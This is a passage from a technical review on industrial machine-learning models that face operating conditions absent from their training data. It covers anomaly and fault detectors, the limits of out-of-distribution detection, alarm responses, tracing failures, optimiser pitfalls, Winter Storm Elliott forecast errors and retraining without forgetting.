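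Blakely compared 11 detectors on the simulator and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. He altered recorded readings to imitate cyberattacks and set a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Four of the detectors were classical, including T² and principal component reconstruction. The best of these flagged every altered reading for six of seven kinds of disturbance on the simulator and seven of nine on the loop. Two were neural, one of them an autoencoder. The better of these flagged at least 89% of altered readings for two kinds of disturbance on the simulator, but no more than about 12% for any kind on the loop.

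Hartung and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with a best average F1 of 0.624 for deep learning and 0.562 for the classical methods. The two studies differ in their anomalies, their measures and how much they tuned the detectors, so neither establishes which type is better. Blakely's comparison also slightly favours the classical group, because it compares the best of four classical methods with the best of two deep learning methods. According to both studies, a detection rate measured on a simulator does not predict the rate in a plant.

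A plant can benefit from running detectors that measure different things. When Blakely froze the readings of some of the loop's sensors far from their usual values, principal component reconstruction perfectly separated the altered readings from normal ones, and T² and the autoencoder did nearly as well. A detector that looks for rapid changes did worse than chance, because a frozen sensor's readings change less than a working sensor's.

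### New conditions and faults

Many fault detectors learn only from healthy machines and treat any unusual reading as a possible fault. A healthy machine in a new operating condition also produces unusual readings, so its anomaly score can be as high as a faulty machine's in a familiar condition. The healthy machine should normally keep running while someone collects data, but the faulty one may need to stop. *TARD* (2025) reports that a fault detector trained on one machine frequently has a high false-alarm rate on another. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that even on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, a detector trained in one operating mode may not work in the others.

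One approach is to learn relations between sensors that change less with the operating condition than the readings do. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on healthy data to predict one type of signal, such as vibration, from the others, such as motor current and speed. The squared prediction error is the anomaly score. Because the network doesn't receive the signal it predicts, it cannot copy a fault in that signal straight to its output, as an ordinary autoencoder may.

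The main test used a 5.5 kW induction motor at five loads. In the hardest version, the researchers trained only on healthy-motor data at 0% and 25% load, then tried to detect one broken rotor bar at every load. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for each load.

| Load | Predicting one type of signal from the others | Autoencoder on the best single type | Autoencoder on all types joined together |
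|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50% (withheld) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 75% (withheld) | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 100% (withheld) | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The new method was clearly better at the two highest loads, where the autoencoder on a single type of signal gave healthy motors higher scores than faulty ones. At full load the new method was only slightly better than chance, but this fault is hard to detect there even with every load in the training data, when the result was still only 0.73. In a milder test that withheld 25% and 75% load, the autoencoder on a single type of signal did slightly better at both.

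The networks for the other two machines confused new conditions with faults. On a rotating machine with loads of 0, 2 and 4 newton-metres, a network trained only at 0 scored at least 0.97 at detecting faults when the researchers tested each load separately, but 0.87 when they pooled the loads. On a brushless motor, the results were between 0.86 and 1.00 at each speed and 0.68 overall. Suppose healthy machines have anomaly scores of around 1 at low load and 3 at high load, and faulty machines have scores of around 2 and 4. Faults are easy to detect at either load alone, but a threshold low enough to catch them at low load also raises an alarm on every healthy machine at high load.

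Jensen and colleagues therefore gave each operating condition its own threshold, μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of healthy scores in that condition and κ sets how strict the alarm is. For a condition absent from training, the threshold starts from the average over familiar conditions. Whenever a score s is low enough to look healthy, the method replaces μ with (1 − α)μ + αs, where α is small, and updates σ similarly.

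The paper gives accuracy, precision and recall for this threshold. Together they determine the false-alarm rate, which a plant needs to know.

| Machine and withheld conditions | Faulty windows caught | Healthy windows with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Induction motor with one broken bar, three highest loads | 92% | 6% |
| Rotating machine, two highest loads | 99.7% | 61% |
| Brushless motor, lower speeds | 95% | 16% |

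The 94% accuracy on the rotating machine looks good only because about nine in ten test windows were faulty. Each window lasts a tenth of a second, so even a 6% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds. A plant would have to combine many windows before alerting anyone.

The method also assumes that the operating condition is known and takes only a few fixed values. It further assumes that a machine healthy just before a change of condition is still healthy just after it. In the tests, every new condition began with healthy data. If a higher load causes a fault, the threshold may adjust to the faulty machine. It could also adjust to a fault that grows slowly enough. The induction-motor data consist of 25 experiments, one for each combination of five states of health and five loads, so some of the method's success may be due to differences between recordings rather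 than the fault.

Another approach is to adjust the model to the new signals, as TARD does. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, the classifier was right 37% of the time without adaptation, 37% to 48% with each of seven existing methods of this kind, and 72% with the paper's own method. Like domain adaptation, these methods can learn to treat a fault as normal.

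### What no detector can do without assumptions

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is impossible in general, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of records is consistent with infinitely many ways to divide the two. If a dryer's records include feed rates of 62 and 63 tonnes an hour but nothing between them, an engineer cannot tell from the records alone whether 62.5 is familiar. Tamang and colleagues make the similar point that an algorithm that works on some kinds of unseen data can always fail on another kind, unless the engineer has prior knowledge or constraints.

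The problem becomes solvable if every unfamiliar input is more than τ away from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a record and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as records accumulate. If the familiar range also has a known maximum size, the engineer can calculate in advance how many records are enough. For feed rates from 50 to 80 tonnes an hour and a τ of 5, one record in each of six bands is enough. With ten such variables, there are 6¹⁰ combinations of bands, or about 60 million.

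Garov and Chaudhuri also consider familiar regions that are convex, meaning without dents or holes. If the familiar inputs are also spread continuously through the region, accepting only inputs inside the convex hull of the records works with enough records, but nobody can say in advance how many are enough. The cooling system that ran at high load only in winter does not meet the convexity assumption, because its familiar region has a dent where high load and warm water would be.

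A plant can avoid much of this difficulty by checking only whether the current load, speed, feed and ambient temperature form a combination that the records contain, rather than looking for anything unfamiliar among 300 sensors. This check immediately catches 95% load with 26 °C water, but it misses changes in other variables, such as a new supplier's material or an ageing lamp above an inspection camera. Combining it with a score on the other sensors covers some of those cases and helps separate new conditions from faults.

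| Known operating variables | Low sensor score | High sensor score |
|---|---|---|
| Combination in the records | Normal running | Possible fault, or a change in something unlisted |
| Combination not in the records | The model is extrapolating, even if the readings look ordinary | New condition, fault or both: someone has to inspect the machine |

An engineer can test a detector the same way as a model, by withholding one operating condition from its training data and checking whether it flags that condition. To test its response to faults, the engineer can withhold whole types of fault while choosing its settings, then test it on those types. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends withholding types this way because researchers can tune later detectors to any published set of anomalies.

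### Responses to an alarm

An alert is useful only if the plant has already decided how to respond. Hodge and colleagues say a safety-critical system needs a plan that covers the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's effects, and the steps to correct the cause.

Holding the last trusted value is the simplest response to an unfamiliar input, and it keeps a controller steady through a brief disturbance. It suits a soft sensor for a slow process. If a product's purity can change by at most 0.02 percentage points a minute, a held value is off by at most 0.2 points after ten minutes but may be off by 1.2 points after an hour. An inspection camera has no value to hold because each part is a different object, but the system can send doubtful parts to a person.

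A simpler model suits conditions that last for hours or days, especially if it follows a physical law that still applies there. For example, the cube law is much safer than a decision tree for a fan running faster than any recorded speed. The engineer should test the simpler model on withheld conditions too, since it may also be wrong in unfamiliar ones. It also must not depend on the sensor that set off the alarm, or a fault in that sensor will make both models wrong.

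Limiting the output keeps the main model in service but restricts the harm it can do. A plant might let a soft sensor change the steam flow by no more than 5%, whatever it predicts. This protects against absurd values even when the detector misses the unfamiliar input, but not against plausible wrong values within the limits. If the quadratic dog model's output may not fall below zero, its estimate for the Great Dane rises from −794 kcal to 0, which is still useless.

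An operator can recognise situations that nobody planned for, phone the laboratory or look at the machine. Handing over to an operator suits rare, serious cases where there is time to act. But operators have limited attention, and *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that they learn to ignore a detector that often gives false alarms. CISA says that alarm errors also distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It adds that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it.

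A plant can use these responses in sequence. A soft sensor might hold its value for ten minutes, then switch to a simpler model, and call an operator if the alarm lasts an hour. A process that could become dangerous within minutes should go straight to a safe state. The engineer can keep the system from switching back and forth by requiring the score to stay well below the threshold for some time before the main model returns.

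CISA's guidance supports most of these measures. The agency asks operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. It advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says plants should update their safety procedures to cover possible failures of the AI system and explain how to bypass or replace it. The guidance is advisory and leaves the choice of thresholds to each plant.

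It also recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs. Logged inputs that set off an alarm are the plant's first records of a condition missing from the training data. Once someone has measured the correct outputs for these inputs, engineers can add both to the training data.

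## How the failures appear in practice and how to trace them

A model usually still produces plausible numbers when its inputs fall outside its training data, so people tend to notice the failure elsewhere, such as in a laboratory result or a customer complaint. A chart of the model's output can even look perfect if a controller acts on that output. For example, a controller that adjusts a dryer until the soft sensor reads 4.5% moisture will hold the reading at 4.5%, whatever the powder's real moisture is. Engineers therefore need independent measurements to see the errors, and the pattern of the errors often suggests the cause.

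### Signs of a gap in the training data

If a soft sensor uses decision trees and moisture in its training records never exceeded 5.2%, its estimate levels off there while laboratory results climb to 6% or 7%. An input sensor that has reached the top of its scale, or software that cuts off high values, can have the same effect. If the raw inputs still vary while the estimate stays flat, the model is the more likely cause.

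Linear regression and many neural networks continue in a straight line beyond their training data, so their error tends to grow with distance from the data, as it did for the line fitted to the small dogs. An engineer can easily see this pattern by plotting the error against load, but may miss it on a chart against time. A flow meter with the wrong scale also causes errors that grow with load, but those errors appear at loads within the training data too, while errors from a gap begin near the edge of the data.

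A fault classifier labels a new kind of fault as one it was trained on, often with high confidence. Mechanics may discover the error when they remove bearings reported to have inner-ring damage and find the rings undamaged. If the signals from these bearings resemble one another but not the inner-ring training examples, the fault is probably new. If they resemble another known fault, the classifier is probably confusing the two classes.

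A change of product or season shifts many sensor readings at once, and an anomaly detector trained on data from the old product or season may raise repeated alarms. The timing alone does not establish the cause, because crews often replace parts and sensors during a changeover. If the alarms stop when the plant returns to the old product and start again with the new one, a damaged sensor is an unlikely cause.

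### Models that recommend set points

Unlike a soft sensor, which receives whatever inputs the plant produces, an optimiser chooses its own. It tries many set points in a model and recommends the one with the best predicted result. JPT's *Physics Unlocks Big Data for Asset-Heavy Industries*, by an engineer at the software company Cognite, calls production optimisation and big data practically contradictory. Its example is an old oil field, where the aim is to run under operating conditions that the field has not run under before, so there are no data for them. If there were plenty of data, the field would already be running close to its best, and further improvement might be worth little.

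Suppose a reactor's true yield, in per cent, is 90 − 0.02 × (T − 190)², where T is the temperature in °C. The records cover 170 to 180 °C, where the yield rises from 82% to 88%. A straight line through those two points rises by 0.6 percentage points per degree. An optimiser allowed to go up to 200 °C will choose 200 °C, because the line predicts a yield of 100% there. The true yield at 200 °C is 88%, the same as at 180 °C.

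A model whose output stays flat beyond its training data can also mislead an optimiser. If the records end at 80 tonnes an hour, a decision tree predicts the same power use at 95 tonnes as at 80. The predicted energy use per tonne therefore falls by 16%, and an optimiser that minimises it will raise the feed rate.

Even if a model's errors are random, an optimiser tends to pick set points where the model overestimates the yield. Suppose 50 set points all have the same true yield. The model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points at 40 familiar set points and 3 points at 10 unfamiliar ones. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the set point with the highest predicted yield is unfamiliar about 99% of the time. The predicted gain averages about 4.6 points, but the real gain is zero. A test on randomly chosen set points would not reveal this, because the errors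 average out to zero.

Unfavourable errors can last longer. If the model underestimates a good set point, the optimiser does not recommend it, so the plant never collects the data that would correct the model.

To limit these problems, an engineer can keep the search close to recorded combinations, or subtract from each prediction a margin that grows with its uncertainty. The engineer can also move in small steps and measure after each one. In the reactor example, a step to 185 °C gives a yield of 89.5% instead of the predicted 91%, which already shows that the line is wrong.

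### A procedure for tracing a failure

The same error can come from a gap in the training data, drift or a broken input, and each needs a different fix. An engineer can tell them apart in five steps.

1. Check the sensors and the data processing. Compare doubtful instruments with a reference, and look for filled-in values, changed units, late data and recent software updates. A wrong input makes every later step unreliable.
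2. Locate the input relative to the training data. Check the combination of values as well as each value separately.
3. Compare with similar past conditions. Find recent periods when the plant ran in well-recorded conditions, and see whether the model was still accurate then.
4. Obtain a few correct measurements, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.
5. Decide on the cause, allowing for more than one.

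| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The error disappears when the engineer corrects the inputs | Broken input | Fix the sensor or software and leave the model alone |
| Inputs correct, small error in familiar conditions, large error in unfamiliar ones | Gap | Add data from the missing condition and keep the old records |
| Inputs correct, large error even in familiar conditions | Drift | Update on recent data and drop old records that no longer hold |

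In this invented case, a soft sensor estimates the moisture of powder leaving a dryer. Its training data cover feed rates from 50 to 80 tonnes an hour, and within that range its errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The plant then raises its top rate to 95 tonnes an hour. Four weeks later, the laboratory measures 6.1% moisture in a sample when the soft sensor reads 4.9%. During the same month, a crew also replaced the thermometer in the dryer's air inlet.

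The engineer compares the new thermometer with a reference and finds that it reads 3 °C too high. The model lowers its moisture estimate by 0.05 points for each extra degree, so correcting the temperature raises the estimate to 5.05%. That leaves an error of 1.05 points. Air temperature and air flow are within their recorded ranges, but the feed rate is 15 tonnes an hour above the highest on record.

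The night shift still runs at 75 tonnes an hour, so the engineer can compare against familiar conditions. The engineer takes three laboratory samples at each of three feed rates and recalculates the estimates with the corrected temperature.

| Feed rate (tonnes an hour) | Average laboratory result | Estimate with corrected temperature | Remaining error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4.17% | 4.15% | 0.02 |
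| 85 | 4.90% | 4.60% | 0.30 |
| 95 | 6.10% | 5.05% | 1.05 |

An average of three samples has a standard error of about 0.09 points. The error at 75 tonnes an hour is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the error at 85 is more than three standard errors from zero. Most of the failure seems to come from a gap in the training data, and a small part from the thermometer. An error of about 1 point at 75 tonnes an hour as well would have suggested drift. The engineer recalibrates the thermometer and collects more samples between 80 and 95 tonnes an hour. Until the model is retrained on these samples, operators rely on laboratory measurements above 80 tonnes an hour.

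These measurements cannot rule out every kind of drift. Worn mixing blades might still work at 75 tonnes an hour but leave wet lumps at 95. The plant has no older records at 95 for comparison, so the engineer would have to inspect the blades.

### Telling a change in the plant from a fault in the data

An input cannot always be checked against a reference. Suppose a fault model uses the number of times a machine stopped in the past day, and this number drops to zero. The machine may be running better, or the link to the stoppage log may have failed and the software may have filled the blanks with zeros. The model receives the same input in both cases, but a failed link does not change the machine's condition.

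*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by distinguishing the true inputs X from the recorded inputs X\*. A population change alters P(X, Y), the distribution of the true inputs and correct outputs, while a data fault alters P(X\*|X), which describes how software turns the true inputs into records. Both can cause the same change in P(X\*), so a detector that monitors only the recorded inputs cannot distinguish them.

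The main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. The researchers made listening counts fall in two ways, then tried to estimate the model's new F1 score without knowing who had cancelled. Importance weighting, which reweights the older records, is right if customers' behaviour has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to older ones and uses the older records' known outcomes, which is right if only the way listening is recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

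| What changed | Assuming no change in the score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed data link filled in zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption held. Otherwise it did worse than assuming that the score had not changed.

The researchers' own method relies on logs that show, for example, which values were missing, how old each data snapshot was and which software version produced it. It reproduces the logged fault on older records whose outcomes are known. It then reweights those records to match the current population, using data that the fault did not affect, and runs the model on them. To estimate what a repair is worth, it repeats the test without that one fault:

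gain from repair = performance with the fault repaired − current performance

Both terms use the current population and include all other known faults.

When values were missing from the streaming data, the combined method estimated the F1 score with an average error of 0.068. The error was 0.095 when the researchers reproduced only the population change and 0.102 when they reproduced only the fault. The combined method was best in most comparisons, but on loan data with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate.

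In a simulated 12-week example, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In one week, a large share of records failed to link to customer profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. In another week, replacing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

The researchers simulated all the faults, and in the main tests they assumed someone had already identified them correctly. The data came from subscriptions, taxi trips, loans and a general collection of benchmark tasks, so results in a plant could differ. The method also requires the older records to cover the current population. It could help the dryer's engineer estimate the effect of a faulty thermometer at 75 tonnes an hour, but not at 95, because there are no older records at that rate to reweight.

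### Demand forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott

Several electricity grid operators underestimated demand during Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed much of North America just before Christmas 2022. S&P Global (2023) collected their explanations and reported errors of up to 9%, against a usual target of 3% or less. The table shows how far peak demand exceeded the forecast, as a share of actual demand where the operators gave both figures.

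| Grid operator | Shortfall in the forecast | Operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| PJM, eastern US | 7% on 23 December | The model had no example of such a temperature drop together with a holiday and a weekend |
| MISO, central US | 6% on 23 December | No December day in the records came close to the expected temperatures |
| SPP, Great Plains | 9% | Too little historical data on extreme wind chill |
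| ERCOT, Texas | 8% on 22 December, 4% on 23 December | A software update counted the holiday reduction twice |

PJM's case is the best documented. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), its forecast combined several models trained on three years of data. It predicted a peak of about 127,000 MW for 23 December, but the actual peak was 136,010 MW. PJM told S&P Global that "the model had never seen the conditions" of that day. In some areas the temperature fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours. The previous record in PJM's region was 22 °F (12 °C), during the 2014 polar vortex, which was too long ago to be in the training data.

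The peak was about equal to the one PJM had forecast for a typical winter and was outside its ten highest winter peaks, but it was very unusual for the time of year. PJM (2023) compared demand over the holiday weekend with the previous ten years and called it an "extreme outlier in magnitude and timing". As with the cooling system that ran at high load only in winter, the gap was in the combination of conditions, here the level of demand and the time of year.

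PJM also considered drift, but its staff examined statistics on electric heating and found no switch to it large enough to explain the low forecast. Errors in the weather forecasts used as model inputs are another possible cause. A demand forecast made several days ahead was 14% too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’*. Much of the improvement in later forecasts probably came from newer weather forecasts and manual adjustments. PJM's explanation is therefore plausible, but it does not show how much of the remaining error came from missing training conditions. Running the same models on the actual weather, and then running models trained on a longer history, would help measure this.

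PJM's forecasters also misread the low demand on the morning of 23 December, which was below the forecast. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would keep doing so the next day, but demand on 24 December was 9% higher than forecast. PJM had expected about 158,000 MW of capacity on 23 December, but generators failed in large numbers, which contributed more to its emergency than the forecasts did. It avoided cutting off customers.

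MISO checked its records for similar days, which is more direct evidence of a gap, but its statement covers only December, and a model might have learned the effect of severe cold from January and February. SPP was less certain and said its models might also have lowered the forecast to account for snow and ice that never came. ISO New England forecast its peak accurately. Its spokesman suggested that temperatures there were closer to normal, which gave the model more relevant history, but New England also depends less on electric heating.

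Without an investigation, ERCOT's failure would have looked like the others. ERCOT (2023) reports that it had recently updated its forecasting software, and the new version subtracted the usual holiday reduction in demand twice. More training data on cold weather would not have fixed this. ERCOT noticed that the forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low and switched to two backup models, but their forecasts were also too low, which it blames on their simpler design. It also says the cold front arrived earlier and was more severe than forecast. The software's supplier, Itron, denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT had not had time to test the changes thoroughly. The storm was Texas's second coldest in 15 years, so a lack of similar records may also have contributed.

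FERC (2023), the US federal energy regulator, listed load forecasting among the problems that earlier inquiries had also found. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2025), PJM now runs a second model with a longer history alongside the first, and has a process for adjusting forecasts when extreme weather makes errors more likely. During a cold spell in January 2024, PJM's forecast error stayed within its 3% threshold (*Winter Storm Gerri*, 2024). That is encouraging, but the peak came on an ordinary working day in mid-January, so the cold spell did not test the combination that had caused trouble in 2022.

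These cases come from one industry and one storm, so they cannot show how often coverage gaps cause failures in factories, on inspection lines or in vehicles. Grid operators publish reviews after emergencies, but a manufacturer may have no reason to report that a soft sensor gave wrong readings for a month. Large, visible failures are also more likely to be published. Even a longer list would not give a failure rate, because nobody counts the times a model coped with a new condition.

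### Updating a model without losing old conditions

Once an engineer has traced a failure to a gap in the training data or to drift, the model usually needs retraining. *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of updating a neural network at a 660 MW thermal power plant. The network used six temperatures and two oxygen readings to estimate the drop in flue gas pressure across an air preheater, which uses exhaust heat to warm incoming air.

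The researchers trained one network on two 5-day batches of January data and another on two 8-day batches. Both worked for the rest of January but failed between 7 and 10 April, where failure meant a daily error above twice the original test error three times in a row. The researchers then updated each network with the batch in which it had failed and the one before it. At one record every eight minutes, this was about 1,800 records (10 days) for the first network and 2,880 (16 days) for the second. The researchers tested the updated networks on the rest of April. The table gives the root-mean-square error, on the paper's scale.

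| Network | 5-day batches | 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on January test data | 0.0381 | 0.0385 |
| Last layer retrained | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| All layers retrained | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Ensemble of updated networks | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

The paper describes the ensemble as the most accurate method for 5-day batches, but in its figures retraining the last layer is more accurate. That would make sense, because a small amount of data is enough to adjust only a few weights. With 8-day batches, retraining all the layers restored the original accuracy. These results come from one failure at one plant and are too few to establish a general rule.

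Computing took little time. For the original networks, finding good settings took 868 seconds with 5-day batches and 1,113 seconds with 8-day batches, while training took 14 and 28 seconds. In the updates, too, the search for settings took longer than the training. Ashraf and colleagues report that the ensemble was the slowest method with 5-day batches, and that retraining all layers was the fastest with 8-day batches once the settings were fixed. For many soft sensors, a shortage of correct outputs is a bigger constraint than computing time. This plant measured the pressure drop automatically, but a laboratory that analyses six samples a day would provide only 60 correct values in 10 days.

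The cause of the failure in April is unclear. Both the inputs and the relations between variables had changed since January. The interval between records had also shortened from ten minutes to eight, which the researchers say may have contributed. The failure could therefore involve a seasonal gap, drift in the equipment, a change in data processing or some mixture of these. Retraining can lower the error in all of these cases, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

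Updating a model on recent data alone can also make it less accurate in older conditions, because nothing in the training preserves accuracy on examples that the update leaves out. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting.

In the dog example, the straight line fitted to the nine small dogs predicts that a 5 kg dog needs 229 kcal a day, close to the true 234. If an engineer refits the line on three large dogs alone, weighing 60, 70 and 80 kg, it becomes almost exact for a 70 kg Great Dane but predicts 511 kcal for the 5 kg dog, more than twice what it needs. Refitting on all 12 dogs gives 241 kcal for the small dog and 1,691 for the Great Dane, whose true need is 1,694.

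Keeping the old records works here because they are still correct, whereas drift would have made some of them wrong. A plant that discards records by age alone can recreate a gap it has already filled. For example, if PJM's three-year training period moves forward with each update, the records from Elliott dropped out of the training data at the end of 2025.

One remedy is to mix a sample of older records into each update, called experience replay. Another is to penalize moving the weights far from their old values. Ashraf and colleagues also describe just-in-time learning, which fits a small local model to the past records most similar to the current input. This method can still use records from old conditions, but it may fail in a new condition because there are no similar records.

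An engineer can measure forgetting by setting aside records from each operating condition and testing every updated model on all of them. Ashraf and colleagues warn that retraining all layers increases the risk of forgetting, but they do not report testing the updated networks on the January data.
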